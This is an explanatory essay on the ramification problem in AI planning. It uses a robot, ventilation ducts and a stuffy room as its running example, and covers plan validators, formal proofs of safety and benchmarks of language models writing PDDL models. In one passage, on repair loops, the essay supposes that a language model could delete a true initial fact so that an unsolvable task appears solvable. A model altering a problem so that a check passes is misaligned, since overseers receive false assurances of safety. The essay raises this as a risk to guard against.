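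Deciding whether a one-step plan exists is as hard as any problem in EXPTIME when the domain has derived predicates, because evaluating recursive rules can already be that hard. If there are no derived predicates, deciding whether a plan of polynomially many steps exists is in PSPACE. A compact translation would turn the harder problem into the easier one. Since the translator may take unlimited time, the proof also needs an older result by Richard Karp and Richard Lipton.

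The theorem depends on recursion and on predicates with variables. If no derived predicate refers back to itself, there is a polynomial-time translation whose plans are as long as the originals (rules with complex formulas must first be rewritten as simple ones). The modeller can therefore remove *stuffy* from the duct model without lengthening plans, by writing `(and (blocked1) (blocked2))` wherever it occurs. The theorem does apply to rules like the one for *aired*. If the modeller first replaces all variables with particular objects, a simple translation keeps plans polynomial in length, but that replacement may already have made the list of facts huge.

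A general translation is available if longer plans are acceptable. It adds actions that apply the rules layer by layer, and it makes every ordinary action that could affect a derived fact erase the old derived values. Before the planner can use a derived fact again, it must insert the added actions until nothing new follows. In the worst case, this makes plans exponentially longer.

Thiébaux and colleagues compared this translation with a version of the planner FF that handles derived predicates directly. They used 30 random problems of each size in most versions of the blocks world, a standard test in which a robot restacks blocks. The extended planner was clearly faster in five of six versions. They also tried replacing the non-recursive predicates with their definitions, which has no drawback in theory. In the version with four actions, FF then failed on problems with more than four blocks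 because the formulas in the preconditions had become too complex for it to preprocess.

An earlier translation by Gazen and Knoblock (1997) can lead to unsafe plans. It turns each rule into an extra action that derives a fact, but the planner need not use that action. In the duct room, the rule becomes an action that makes *stuffy* true when both ducts are blocked. With the plant on duct 1, a planner can put the television on duct 2, leave out the extra action and satisfy the goal "duct 2 blocked and room not stuffy". The original problem has no such plan. Thiébaux and colleagues point out this error with a two-predicate example, and it can occur wherever the model requires a derived fact to be false.

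### What a plan checker does

A planner is a large program with many optimisations, so users often check its output with a much simpler one. A plan checker, or validator, takes the model and a finished plan and does the following:

1. It checks that the model is well formed, for example that no two actions share a name.
2. It sets the current state to the initial state.
3. For the next action in the plan, it looks up the description, fills in the objects and tests the precondition in the current state. If the test fails, it rejects the plan.
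4. It deletes the facts that the action makes false, adds those it makes true, and goes back to step 3 until no actions are left.
5. It accepts the plan if the goal is true in the final state.

The initial state lists the true facts, and the checker treats everything else as false. If a modeller leaves out `(blocked1)` because they do not know whether the plant is on duct 1, the checker treats duct 1 as clear. To cover both possibilities, the modeller must run the checker twice. Covering every combination of ten unknown facts takes 1,024 runs.

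*VAL*, by Howey, Long and Fox (2004), describes the best-known plan checker. They built it for the third International Planning Competition, whose entrants produced more than 5,000 plans, and later extended it to the more advanced parts of PDDL 2.1. VAL is an optimised C++ program with no correctness theorem, and users trust it because it has worked well.

*A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions* (Abdulaziz and Lammich, 2018) reports errors in the plan checker VAL. If an action requires `(P OA OB)`, VAL accepts a state that contains `(P O AOB)` instead, because the two pairs of names form the same string when joined. VAL can therefore declare an invalid plan valid, an error that the competition problems had not revealed. VAL also crashed on 111 of those problems. INVAL, a checker that Patrik Haslum wrote in Common Lisp to follow the definition of PDDL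 more closely, never finishes on some models.

Abdulaziz and Lammich wrote a new checker together with a proof of its correctness in Isabelle/HOL, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. They state the theorem as an equivalence:

check_plan P πs = Inr ↔ wf_problem P ∧ valid_plan P πs

Here P is the planning problem, πs is the plan, and Inr is the result "accepted". The checker therefore accepts a plan if and only if the problem is well formed and the plan is valid. A plan is valid if its actions have suitable arguments, each action's precondition is true when the action is executed, and the goal is true at the end. The theorem holds for every problem and plan in the supported part of PDDL, but it does not cover the code that reads the files and prints the result. One also has to trust Isabelle and agree with the definition of a valid plan, which is 50 lines long, compared with 224 lines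 of C++ in VAL. The checker is about as fast as VAL.

It supports basic actions, types, constants, action costs, equality, and preconditions with "not" and "or". It does not support conditional effects or derived predicates, so it accepts neither version of the duct model. Abdulaziz and Lammich explain that planning researchers disagree about what PDDL's axioms and durative actions mean, which makes them hard to formalise. The easiest way to adapt the duct model is to drop *stuffy* and write the specification as `(or (not (blocked1)) (not (blocked2)))` in the goal and every precondition. The modeller can also split each `put` action in two, as in STRIPS.

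In *Semantics of AI Planning Languages*, Abdulaziz and Lammich provide a second checker, with the same kind of theorem, for Fast Downward's internal format. The format allows conditional effects but not derived predicates, and each action may contain only one effect on any variable. The duct model with conditional effects fits these limits. But the theorem is about the translated model, so the checker would not detect an error in the translation from PDDL. Abdulaziz and Koller extended the work to actions that take time in *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (2022).

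The Isabelle files also contain a theorem by Lifschitz about the relation between the model and what the actions really do. Call an action description sound if, whenever the precondition is true, the real action can happen and has these results:

- Every fact on the add list becomes true.
- Every fact on the delete list becomes false, unless it is also on the add list.
- Every other fact keeps its value.

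If the initial state is correct and every description in the plan is sound, then everything in the checker's final state is true after the real actions. A description that omits a ramification, such as a `put2` that does not mention *stuffy*, violates the third condition for soundness, inertia. The theorem then no longer applies, and the checker cannot detect this because it has only the description. This is a particular concern when a language model writes the descriptions. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark on which at most 34.2 per cent of language models' translations into PDDL had the right meaning.

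A plan checker considers one plan at a time. To show that a robot can never make the room stuffy, one makes *stuffy* the goal and proves that no plan reaches it. Some planners can output a certificate that no plan exists. *Formally Verified Validator for Unsolvability Certificates for Automated Planning* describes a checker for these certificates that is proved correct in Lean 4, another proof checker. *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (2025) addresses the same task for problems with timing.

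### Leaving the indirect effects to a reasoner

In *Alternating Abduction and Planning over Temporal Dynamic Knowledge Graphs* (July 2026), Sharafi and Shahbazi propose a method that needs neither conditional effects nor derived predicates. They store the state as a knowledge graph, a collection of facts about objects and their relations. A fixed ontology contains general definitions and constraints. An action deletes some stated facts and inserts others, using the same formula as STRIPS. A reasoner, a program that draws logical conclusions, then works out what follows from the updated facts and the ontology. Anything they don't settle is unknown, whereas in PDDL it would be false.

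They define a solution to the ramification problem by five properties and prove that their update has them:

1. The ontology applies in every new state.
2. Inserted facts are true, and stated facts persist unless the action deletes them.
3. Everything else that changes is a logical consequence of those insertions and deletions.
4. The modeller supplies no list of indirect effects, no list of what may change and no causal rules.
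5. If the effects contradict the ontology, the method reports a contradiction and does not repair it.

The fifth property is valuable for safety. Where minimal change would silently move the plant, this method stops. The third is weaker than it sounds, because a logical consequence can run against the direction of cause. Suppose the ontology defines a stuffy room as one with both ducts blocked, and the robot puts the television on duct 2. The result depends on which facts somebody had recorded:

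| Recorded beforehand | After the action | Verdict on "the room is fresh" |
|---|---|---|
| plant on duct 1 | room stuffy | false |
| plant on duct 1, air fresh | contradiction | the method stops and reports it |
| nothing | air unknown | not provable |
| air fresh | air fresh, duct 1 clear | proved |

In the last row, somebody noticed that the air was fresh but did not look at duct 1. The recorded fact persists, and the reasoner concludes from it that duct 1 is clear. If the plant is in duct 1, the reasoner proves an unsafe plan safe without reaching a contradiction. Sharafi and Shahbazi give an abstract example of this and note that Winslett's method, which updates every state the world might be in, does not draw such conclusions. A modeller can avoid the error by never recording a defined property such as *stuffy* as a fact of its own. PDDL enforces this by not allowing derived predicates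 in the initial state.

Sharafi and Shahbazi list other limits. If a rule inserts a fact that conflicts with an old one, the ontology does not determine whether the action replaces the old fact or fails, so the modeller must write that choice into the rule. An action cannot delete a fact that only follows from others. For example, an action meant to remove stuffiness changes nothing while both ducts stay blocked. Every action has a single outcome, so the model cannot represent a television that may slip from the robot's grip. Each check follows one sequence of events, so the method cannot prove that a property is true in every possible future.

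The guarantee also depends on the reasoner giving correct answers. Sharafi and Shahbazi's tools gave identical results with five reasoners on small problems. But with the faster incremental modes, which update earlier conclusions instead of starting again, some answers were wrong after a fact was removed.

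## Having a language model write the planning model

Every method so far needs a person to write down how the fluents depend on one another. Large language models could take over some of this work. One can ask a language model to track effects itself and propose a plan without a formal model, or to draft the PDDL files that a planner and a checker then use. Since 2024 the best systems have become very good at following effects that somebody has written down. There is less evidence that they can supply unstated effects, which is the harder part of building a model for a safety proof.

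### Working out effects from a description

*ActionReasoningBench* (Handa, Dolin and colleagues, 2024) describes eight standard planning domains to language models in English, gives a starting state and a sequence of 1, 10 or 19 actions, and asks, among other things, what is true afterwards. Some of its 3,498 test questions include added constraints that create indirect effects, with dependencies up to four levels deep. In the blocks world, for example, a block is stable if it is clear and on the table, and clear if no other block is on top of it. Moving one block can therefore make another stable, although the description of the move does not mention stability.

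When such questions required a full list of facts, GPT-4o gave no correct answers, and o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained for longer reasoning, got 18.4 per cent right. The published standard errors imply that this was 7 answers out of 38, so o1-preview's true rate could have been from about 9 to 33 per cent. On true-or-false questions with the same constraints, where guessing would score about 50 per cent, o1-preview scored between 71 and 86 per cent and GPT-4o between 57 and 81, depending on the number of actions.

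GPT-4o could follow direct effects, and without the added constraints it correctly answered between 76 and 83 per cent of the open questions about an action's effects. With the constraints, it often left out the indirect effects, even though the description defined them. Handa and colleagues suspect that it had memorised the public versions of these domains, which lack the added fluents. If so, GPT-4o could make the same mistake with a real building that differs from the textbook version in one important dependency.

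Some of the difficulty comes from asking the language model for everything at once. Wu and Liu (2025), in *ProRAC*, had it compute one state at a time. The model first extracts the initial state, the actions and the question from the text. Then, for each action, it receives a separate request containing only the current state, the action and an English description of the domain, and it checks the preconditions and writes out the next state. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy on questions about effects in one domain from 45.5 to 91.3 per cent. But in a domain with a long list of connected locations, its accuracy on questions about the whole state fell from 80 to 53 per cent, and the smaller GPT-4o mini often did worse with the method than without it.

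These gains do not show that a language model can derive ramifications from a constraint, because the domain descriptions can already contain them. For example, the description of a domain in which hoists move crates states that lifting a crate leaves the pallet or crate beneath it clear, an indirect effect that the description's writer had already worked out.

Wu and Liu matched the mistakes they found to the three classic problems:

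- Frame problem: an object that had nothing to do with the action changed its state.
- Ramification problem: the language model moved a block from the top of another block to the table, but missed that the lower block was now clear.
- Qualification problem: the language model overlooked that an action's preconditions were satisfied, or invented an extra precondition. GPT-4o mini was especially prone to inventing them.

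They also found wrong labels in ActionReasoningBench. In one question, a hoist drops a crate it is not holding, and the answer key marks the sequence as possible. They corrected the errors they found but could not check every question, so small differences between scores on this benchmark mean little.

### Language models as planners

GPT-4o and o1-preview are now old, and their successors are much better at tracking written effects. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, gave language models the PDDL files for 360 new tasks in eight competition domains. The language models had no tools, and the plan checker VAL tested every plan. The dedicated planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. To find out how much the language models relied on familiar words, the researchers also replaced every name in the files with a random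 string. These are the numbers of tasks solved, including results for Gemini 3.1 Pro from a 2026 revision:

| Solver | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (best dedicated planner) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Some of the valid plans had more than 200 steps, and one by GPT-5 had 1,729. A plan is valid only if every action's preconditions are true when the action is executed, so the language model must have kept accurate track of the relevant facts or used a strategy that did not require tracking them all. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised four of the eight domains even under random names, but on three of the four it did not recognise, it did almost as well as it had with the original names.

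However, the PDDL files contain every effect that counts. In the blocks world, for example, the file explicitly lists that stacking one block on another makes the lower block no longer clear. The result therefore shows that frontier systems can follow a written model over hundreds of steps, which ordinary planners and checkers could already do, but not how well they notice a dependency missing from the file.

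Results are also worse when the language model has to act step by step. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, October 2026) reports results on 50 tasks described in English, with a hidden PDDL model that determined whether each action was possible. The best configuration solved 78 per cent of the solvable tasks when it wrote the whole plan in advance, but no configuration solved more than 40 per cent when it acted through tools. An action returned only an acknowledgement, so the agent had to query the current state or work it out. Agents rarely queried it, and most failed runs ended with an action whose precondition was false. Acting through tools was no harder in principle, because an agent could have written the whole plan first and then carried it out.

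Ten of the tasks had no solution, and the systems recognised this in under 10 per cent of attempts. This is a worrying weakness for safety. If a plant is on duct 1, for example, the correct answer to "put the television on duct 2 and keep the room fresh" is that no plan exists. The success rates probably understate what current systems can do, because one of the four language models was Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which is small and several generations old.

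### Files that parse and files that mean the right thing

A language model can avoid many of these errors by writing the files and leaving the search to a planner. The plan is then correct relative to the files, but the files may describe the wrong problem. Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens in *Planetarium*. They gave language models an English description of a task and a domain file, which defines the actions and their effects. The models had to write the matching problem file, which lists the objects, the initial state and the goal. A program then turns the generated file and a reference file into graphs, adds every fact that must be true whenever the goal is reached, and tests whether the graphs are identical apart from object names.

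Of the files that GPT-4o wrote, 96.1 per cent parsed and 94.4 per cent had a solution, but only 24.8 per cent described the right problem. So about 70 per cent were solvable but described the wrong problem. The highest share of correct files was 34.2 per cent, from Gemma 2 27B, an open Google model that the researchers had fine-tuned on the benchmark. Many errors came from adding object types that the domain file did not use, and accuracy was much higher when the program ignored types.

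The figure that Dantas and colleagues cite comes from this benchmark, so it measures how language models from 2024 performed in three small domains. Current systems would probably do much better. However, the language models wrote only the problem file, which is the easier part of modelling, and ramifications belong in the domain file.

A 2026 experiment shows that the choice of formal language also matters. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Asynchronous Planning via Auto-Formalization*, described projects of 5 to 100 steps in English, with a duration for each step and a list of which steps must come first. Four language models either wrote the schedule directly, wrote PDDL 2.1 files for a planner, or wrote a specification for CP-SAT, a general solver for scheduling and other constraint problems. The averages were:

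| | Schedule written directly | PDDL 2.1 files | CP-SAT specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated dependencies included | 61.1% | 10.4% | 99.2% |
| Goals included | 61.4% | 1.1% | 100% |
| Right total time | 40.8% | 45.0% | 98.3% |
| Correct schedule | 39.3% | 5.2% | 94.2% |

Dependencies were missing from 94.08 per cent of the PDDL outputs, and goals were incomplete in 99.50 per cent. In PDDL, "step 2 comes before step 4" needs a fact that step 2 is finished, an effect that makes that fact true, a precondition on step 4 and usually an entry in the goal. If one of these is missing, the planner may still find a schedule that skips required steps, sometimes with the right total time. In CP-SAT, the same dependency is one constraint between two times.

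The researchers then had the language model write only a plain list of actions, durations and dependencies, which an ordinary program translated into PDDL. The share of correct schedules rose from 0.1 to 79.3 per cent. Most of the earlier failures came from inconsistent PDDL rather than from misreading the text. Because the text stated every dependency in this experiment, a high score shows that the language model copied the dependencies faithfully, but it is little evidence of whether the model would have identified one that the text left out.

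### What feedback from a planner can repair

If a generated file is faulty, a program can return the error messages to the language model and ask for a correction. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this on problem files from 13 domains. A validator checks the file, and then the planner Fast Downward tries to solve it. If either step fails, the language model gets the diagnosis and makes a small edit, for up to five rounds. In one example, the file for a delivery task omits the connection between two places, so no vehicle can make the trip and the planner finds no plan. The feedback leads the language model to add the connection.

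Most of the improvement came from extra training on correct examples. For the small model Llama 3.1-8B, training raised the share of readable files that the planner could solve from 9.7 to 80.1 per cent, and feedback raised it to 80.7. Feedback helped GPT-OSS-20B more, but only because training had lowered its share from 37.5 to 29.7 per cent, and feedback brought it back to 37.6.

Feedback from the validator, the planner and the plan checker cannot reveal an effect that nobody wrote down. For example, blocking both ducts might make the air stuffy in one room but not in another, where an open window keeps it fresh. If the files contain no rule about stuffiness, they describe both rooms equally well, so the tools return the same messages for both.

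The feedback also exposes missing useful effects more often than missing harmful ones. If a file lacks a useful effect or a connection, the planner often fails and the language model gets an error message. Omitting a harmful effect lets more plans satisfy the goal and the safety specification, so the planner succeeds sooner. For example, a duct model without the stuffiness rule passes in the first round.

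Repair could introduce an error into a correct file. Suppose the file correctly records that the plant is on duct 1 and requires the room to stay fresh. No plan exists, so the loop prompts the language model for a change. Deleting `(blocked1)` from the initial state makes the problem solvable, and the loop stops. Jiang and colleagues tell the language model to preserve the intended meaning, but nothing in the loop enforces this. Their test could not expose the problem because every task they used had a solution.

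### Dangers missing from the file

If a planner cannot supply a missing effect, the language model has to do so from general knowledge. Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, come closest to testing this. Their benchmark, DESPITE, has 12,279 tasks for robots, drawn from household simulations, a database of social norms and records of injuries. The full version of each task has an extra fluent, a danger counter that starts at zero. Certain actions increase the counter if a condition is true beforehand, and a plan is safe if it reaches the goal with the counter still at zero. For the ducts, the action would look like this:

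```
(:action put2 :precondition (not (blocked2))
   :effect (and (blocked2)
                (when (blocked1) (increase (danger) 1))))
```

The language model receives the task without the counter and the `when` clause, but with the facts needed to foresee the danger. In one example, a robot has to put down a knife, and the file includes the fact that a child is near the table. The robot can reach the goal by putting the knife on the table or by putting it in a drawer and closing the drawer, but only the first plan raises the hidden counter. A program then runs the language model's plan against the full version of the task, so no other language model has to judge it.

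Zhang, Qu and colleagues tested 23 language models on 1,044 of the harder tasks. Gemini 3 Pro Preview failed to reach the goal in only 0.4 per cent of tasks, but about 28 per cent of its plans were dangerous. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting did best, but 19 per cent of its workable plans still triggered a danger, compared with 52 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Among 18 open models, a tenfold increase in size added about 27 percentage points to the share of tasks solved but only 4.5 points to the share of plans that avoided danger, so larger models completed more tasks safely mainly because they solved more tasks overall.

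Tasks in which the harm fell on surrounding objects or the environment were the hardest to do safely. At least one of seven language models produced an unsafe plan for 74.1 per cent of them, compared with 65.2 per cent of the tasks with a person at risk. Irrelevant actions in the file also made the language models' plans less safe. With 2 to 64 of them added, GPT-5 mini still solved nearly every task, but the share of its plans that avoided danger fell by 24.4 percentage points. Real planning models contain many actions that a given task does not need.

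The rates are higher than they would be on ordinary tasks, because the researchers picked the harder tasks using the failures of earlier language models. They ran the main tests in November 2025, and newer systems may do better. Some of the dangers are also debatable, such as pouring cleaning solution onto a rag before wiping a television. Most importantly, the language models were making plans in these tests, and one that overlooks a danger while planning might name it if someone asked for the side effects of each action.

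The construction of DESPITE provides some evidence on that second task. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, wrote the planning models, including the danger conditions, with up to five rounds of correction. Automatic checks by planners and an automated reviewer rejected 46 per cent of the 33,728 drafts. Human reviewers, applying strict standards, then rejected 32.6 per cent of the remaining 18,219 because of questionable logic, implausible settings or incomplete descriptions of the danger.

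### Reviewing a drafted model

The evidence for any particular way of working is thin. Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck in making language-model agents safe, and give seven of the nine main claims in their review the lowest grade of certainty. Still, the experiments support some precautions for anyone who wants to prove a plan safe in a model that a language model drafted:

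1. Ask the language model for a plain list of fluents, actions and dependencies, and let an ordinary program produce the PDDL. This prevents many inconsistencies, and a domain expert who does not know PDDL can read the list.
2. Compare the initial facts and the goal with the original request before running the planner. A file that parses and has a solution may still describe another problem.
3. Do not let the repair loop change the initial facts, the harmful effects or the safety specification without a person's approval, and accept "no plan exists" as a result.
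4. Run plans that ought to fail. For every task in DESPITE, the toolkit had to find both a safe plan and an unsafe one. In the duct room, the test plan blocks both ducts, and a model without the stuffiness rule gives itself away by accepting it. This works only for harms that someone has already thought of.
5. When circumstances change, edit only the affected parts. In the scheduling experiments, language models that rewrote the whole CP-SAT specification after each change produced correct schedules in 46.1 per cent of cases, against 84.5 per cent when they updated only the constraints that the change affected.
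6. Go through every action with someone who knows the place and ask what else it changes, starting with things that play no part in the task. A language model can suggest candidates, and its suggestions cost little to check. An empty list from it should count for very little, since even the best system in DESPITE walked into about one hidden danger in five.

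## Listing what a safety proof assumes about the rest of the world

If nobody notices that the model is missing a dependency, the verifier can return a proof that contains no mistake even if the plan is unsafe. Finding where the danger entered requires checking what justifies each line of the proof.

### A valid proof that the room stays fresh

Take the duct model with the fluents *blocked1*, *blocked2* and *stuffy* and the actions put1, put2, take1 and take2. The modeller included *stuffy* because the safety specification mentions it, but wrote no rule that connects it to the ducts. The plant is on duct 1, duct 2 is clear and the air is fresh. The plan is to put the television on duct 2. Here is the proof that the plan is safe:

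| Line | Statement | Justification | In the real room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ¬blocked2(S0) | initial state | true |
| 2 | the robot can do put2 in S0 | line 1 and the precondition of put2 | true |
| 3 | blocked2(do(put2, S0)) | direct effect of put2 | true |
| 4 | blocked1(S0) | initial state | true |
| 5 | blocked1(do(put2, S0)) | line 4 and inertia | true |
| 6 | ¬stuffy(S0) | initial state | true |
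| 7 | ¬stuffy(do(put2, S0)) | line 6 and **inertia alone** | **false** |

Lines 6 and 7 contain the whole safety argument, which is that the air is fresh after the action because it was fresh before. Lines 3 and 5 establish that both ducts are now blocked, but line 7 does not depend on them. The proof is valid because every line follows from the model, but a robot that carries out the plan makes the room stuffy.

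Lines 5 and 7 have the same kind of justification, so a proof checker has no reason to treat them differently.

The model also supports a much stronger theorem, that *stuffy* is never true. The modeller listed nothing that changes *stuffy*, so its successor state axiom is stuffy(do(a, s)) ↔ stuffy(s) for every action a. Soutchanski gives an induction axiom for situations: if a property is true in S0 and every action preserves it, it is true in every situation. Since *stuffy* is false in S0 and no action changes it, "never stuffy" is an invariant, a property that is true in every state the system can reach. It holds for plans of any length, including one that puts a mattress on each duct. An auditor should be suspicious when such a strong invariant has such a short proof.

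A consistency check does not help, because the duct model contains no contradiction. Varzinczak (2006), in *What Is a Good Domain Description?*, argues that consistency is too weak a test of a set of action descriptions, and looks for further tests. One of them searches for unwritten laws that the descriptions imply. Suppose that walking turkeys are alive, that teasing a turkey makes it walk, and that one can always tease the turkey. Together these imply that the turkey is immortal. Such a search can reveal bad interactions among the things a modeller wrote, but the duct model's fault is an omission. Varzinczak leaves it to the engineer to decide whether a description fits the world.

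### Missing effects and missing variables

The model in the proof above includes *stuffy* but omits an effect on it, so the theorem about the air is false of the real room.

Leaving out a whole variable can be less harmful. Suppose the modeller did write the stuffiness rule and duct 1 really is clear. The proof that the room stays fresh is then valid and its conclusion is true. But duct 2 blows warm air, and the television overheats. The specification does not mention the television's temperature, so the theorem does not cover it, though a person who reads "safe" on the certificate may well think it covers fires.

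A missing variable can also influence variables that are in the model. Suppose duct 1 has a shutter that closes automatically when the pressure in the pipes rises, and blocking duct 2 raises the pressure. The model has no fluent for pressure, so by inertia duct 1 stays clear after put2, and the model implies that the room stays fresh. In the house, the shutter closes and the air goes stale, so the theorem is false again.

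The shutter is harder to find than the missing stuffiness rule. There the faulty axiom was stuffy(do(a, s)) ↔ stuffy(s), which looks wrong to anyone who knows what ducts are for. With the shutter, the faulty axiom is the one for duct 1:

blocked1(do(a, s)) ↔ a = put1 ∨ (blocked1(s) ∧ a ≠ take1)

It looks perfectly reasonable. Only someone who knows about the shutter, or who asks what else can block duct 1, will object to it.

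A missing variable can make the theorem false if it affects something in the model. Otherwise, it only limits what the theorem covers. If the overheating television gave off smoke, and smoky air counted as stuffy, the theorem about fresh air would be false too. A model can soundly leave out a variable only if it allows for every value the variable might have, which makes the theorem harder to prove.

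### The premises that come with inertia

The premise behind line 7 is causal completeness, the assumption from which Reiter's method derives successor state axioms. *Explanation Closure, Action Closure* calls it the Generalized Completeness Assumption. There is one such assumption per fluent, and each translates into a plain sentence. For the duct model they are:

- Only put1 blocks duct 1, and only take1 clears it.
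- Only put2 blocks duct 2, and only take2 clears it.
- Nothing makes the air stuffy, and nothing makes it fresh again.

Anyone who has lived in a house can tell that the last sentence is false, but the verifier never displays it. A person can sensibly assume inertia because they may go on to look for evidence of a change, but a successor state axiom treats the listed causes of a change as the only ones.

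Several other premises usually come with causal completeness:

| Premise | What it excludes | How it could be false in the duct room |
|---|---|---|
| No exogenous events | changes that something other than the planning agent makes | a visitor puts a suitcase on duct 1 while the robot fetches the television |
| All objects known | objects missing from the model's list | the list omits the plant, so a rule that any object on a duct blocks it leaves duct 1 clear |
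| Exact initial state | wrong or unknown starting facts | somebody last looked at duct 1 yesterday |
| All preconditions known | obstacles nobody wrote down | the robot's grip fails and the television lands on duct 1 |

An exogenous event can falsify a theorem even if every successor state axiom is true. The axiom for duct 1 already lists put1 as a cause, whoever performs it. The mistake is that the verifier was asked about do(put2, S0), but when a visitor performs put1 first, the real history is do(put2, do(put1, S0)). The modeller has to let the visitor's actions occur between the robot's, and the verifier then rejects the plan even if duct 1 is clear at the start.

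Reiter's method does not need the premises about objects and the initial state. Soutchanski's example leaves some blocks unnamed and some starting facts open. PDDL planners do need these premises, because a PDDL file must name every object and settle every starting fact. For preconditions, Soutchanski says he ignores all the "minor" qualifications and assumes that the modeller has supplied everything that matters.

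A model that a neural network learned from data may not contain such premises in readable form. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, observes that operational assumptions, causal dependencies and safety constraints often remain outside today's learned world models. Zou's example is a self-driving car that engineers validated under particular weather and sensor conditions. Once the car is on the road, something has to check whether those conditions still hold.

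### Why one more effect cancels the proof

Suppose that the modeller now adds a single effect:

a = put2 ∧ blocked1(s) → stuffy(do(a, s))

Deriving the successor state axiom again gives

stuffy(do(a, s)) ↔ (a = put2 ∧ blocked1(s)) ∨ stuffy(s)

For put2 in S0 the right-hand side is true, so the new model implies that the room is stuffy after the plan, which is the opposite of line 7.

In classical logic, adding premises never invalidates a theorem, so the modeller must also have removed a premise. It was the closure axiom that no action turns fresh air stuffy, which the modeller replaced when deriving the axioms again. If the modeller had kept it and added the new effect, the two would contradict each other about put2, and every statement would follow from the contradiction, including line 7 and its negation. A closure axiom means that the listed causes are the only ones, so its content changes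 whenever the list changes. A safety proof therefore holds only for the exact list of effects it started from.

Neither the plan file nor the model file states the assumption that the listed effects are complete. The plan file contains only actions, and the model file contains only the effects that somebody thought of. The assumption is in the definition of executing an action, and the theorem about Abdulaziz and Lammich's checker guarantees only that the checker follows this definition. The user sees only the word "accepted", so the output doesn't mention the assumption either.

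### Writing down what does not change

Programmers met the same problem when specifying procedures. A standard specification gives a precondition and a postcondition. A planner assumes that unmentioned facts persist, but a caller who relies only on the postcondition must assume that anything it doesn't mention may have changed. For example, the postcondition of a procedure that marks duct 2 as blocked is that *blocked2* is true at the end. A procedure that also cleared *blocked1* would satisfy this, so a caller cannot conclude anything about duct 1.

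Adding "and nothing else changes" to each postcondition fails when somebody extends the program. If a later version of the procedure must also update a log, the old clause forbids it. In their 1995 paper "On the Frame Problem in Procedure Specifications", Alexander Borgida, John Mylopoulos and Raymond Reiter proposed using explanation closure, a method from AI. For each variable, the specifier writes which procedures may change it and under what conditions. They argued that writing these statements also reminds specifiers of things they forgot to say. For example, a specifier who must complete the sentence "the air becomes stuffy only if…" will probably think of the ducts.

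Many verification languages use a more modest device, the `modifies` clause. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, the procedure looks like this:

```
method Put2()
  requires !blocked2
  modifies this`blocked2
  ensures  blocked2
```

The clause permits the method to change *blocked2* and no other existing data. Dafny's verifier rejects the method if its body might assign to anything else, so a caller can rely on *blocked1* keeping its value.

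TLA+, Leslie Lamport's language for specifying systems, requires more writing. A step is a formula about old values and new ones, and a prime marks the new value:

```
Put2 == /\ ~blocked2
        /\ blocked2' = TRUE
        /\ UNCHANGED <<blocked1, stuffy>>
```

`UNCHANGED <<blocked1, stuffy>>` abbreviates blocked1′ = blocked1 and stuffy′ = stuffy. If the modeller leaves *stuffy* out of the list, the formula allows it to take any value. TLC, the usual model checker for TLA+, then stops with an error because the step does not determine the next state. Forgetting a variable interrupts the check, whereas in PDDL it goes unnoticed. This protection is limited, because a modeller in a hurry can remove the error by adding *stuffy* to the list, and the false proof is then accepted. But a reviewer can find that line and dispute it, as with a false successor state axiom.

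Dafny's verifier can check a `modifies` clause against the code. A modeller's statement that put2 leaves the air unchanged is like a `modifies` clause, but it describes a room's ventilation, and the only way to check it is to study the ventilation.

In their 1997 work on software requirements, Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson distinguished the requirement R (what people want to be true in the world) from the specification S (what the machine does) and the domain knowledge K (what is true of the world regardless of the machine). The argument for a system has the form S, K ⊢ R, which means that S and K together imply R. *Agentic Problem Frames* (Park, 2026) illustrates this with a lift. Sending a control signal belongs to S, and the lift's safe arrival at the right floor belongs to R. S alone does not imply R, because the signal moves the lift only if the motor and cables behave as described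 in K.

In the duct example, the requirement R is that the room is never stuffy, and the specification S is that the robot puts the television on duct 2. With the plant on duct 1, S implies R only if K, the list of assumptions about the world, contains "the air does not depend on the ducts". Listed in K, that sentence is a claim about the house that the person who maintains the ventilation can check.

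Jackson also sorted the parts of the world by how they respond. Causal domains, such as machinery, react predictably. Biddable domains are mostly people, who may refuse a request or do something else. This distinction seems a good guide to when a proof can safely assume inertia. A plant will stay on its duct through the afternoon if nobody touches it, but a duct that is clear now may not be clear in an hour if there are guests. Park reports that Jackson used the term *dependability exposure* for running a machine on unchecked, false assumptions about the world, and regarded it as the fundamental cause of system failure.

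### Verified systems that failed through their premises

Software verification provides some evidence of which premises fail in practice. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three programs that keep copies of data consistent on several computers and have machine-checked proofs. The study combined reading the code and specifications with testing the systems on faulty networks and disks. It found 16 bugs, eleven of them in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the proved program to the operating system. Two were in specifications and three in the verification tools.

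Several of these bugs match the failures in the duct room:

- The algorithms that Chapar implements assume a reliable network. Its shim layer used UDP, a way of sending data that can lose or duplicate packets. When an old packet arrived twice, the server applied the update again and overwrote newer data.
- In Verdi, a server that fell more than 500,000 requests behind could crash the leading server when it tried to catch up. The function that crashed came from verified code, but it ran out of stack memory, a quantity that the proof did not cover. This is a missing variable that acts back on the model.
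- IronFleet's specification did not require the server to execute each request exactly once. Fonseca and colleagues disabled that feature by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification.

Chapar's developers correctly answered that their guarantee holds if the communication properties stated in the model hold, but their own shim layer did not provide those properties. Listing an assumption is evidently not enough if nobody checks that the actual system satisfies it.

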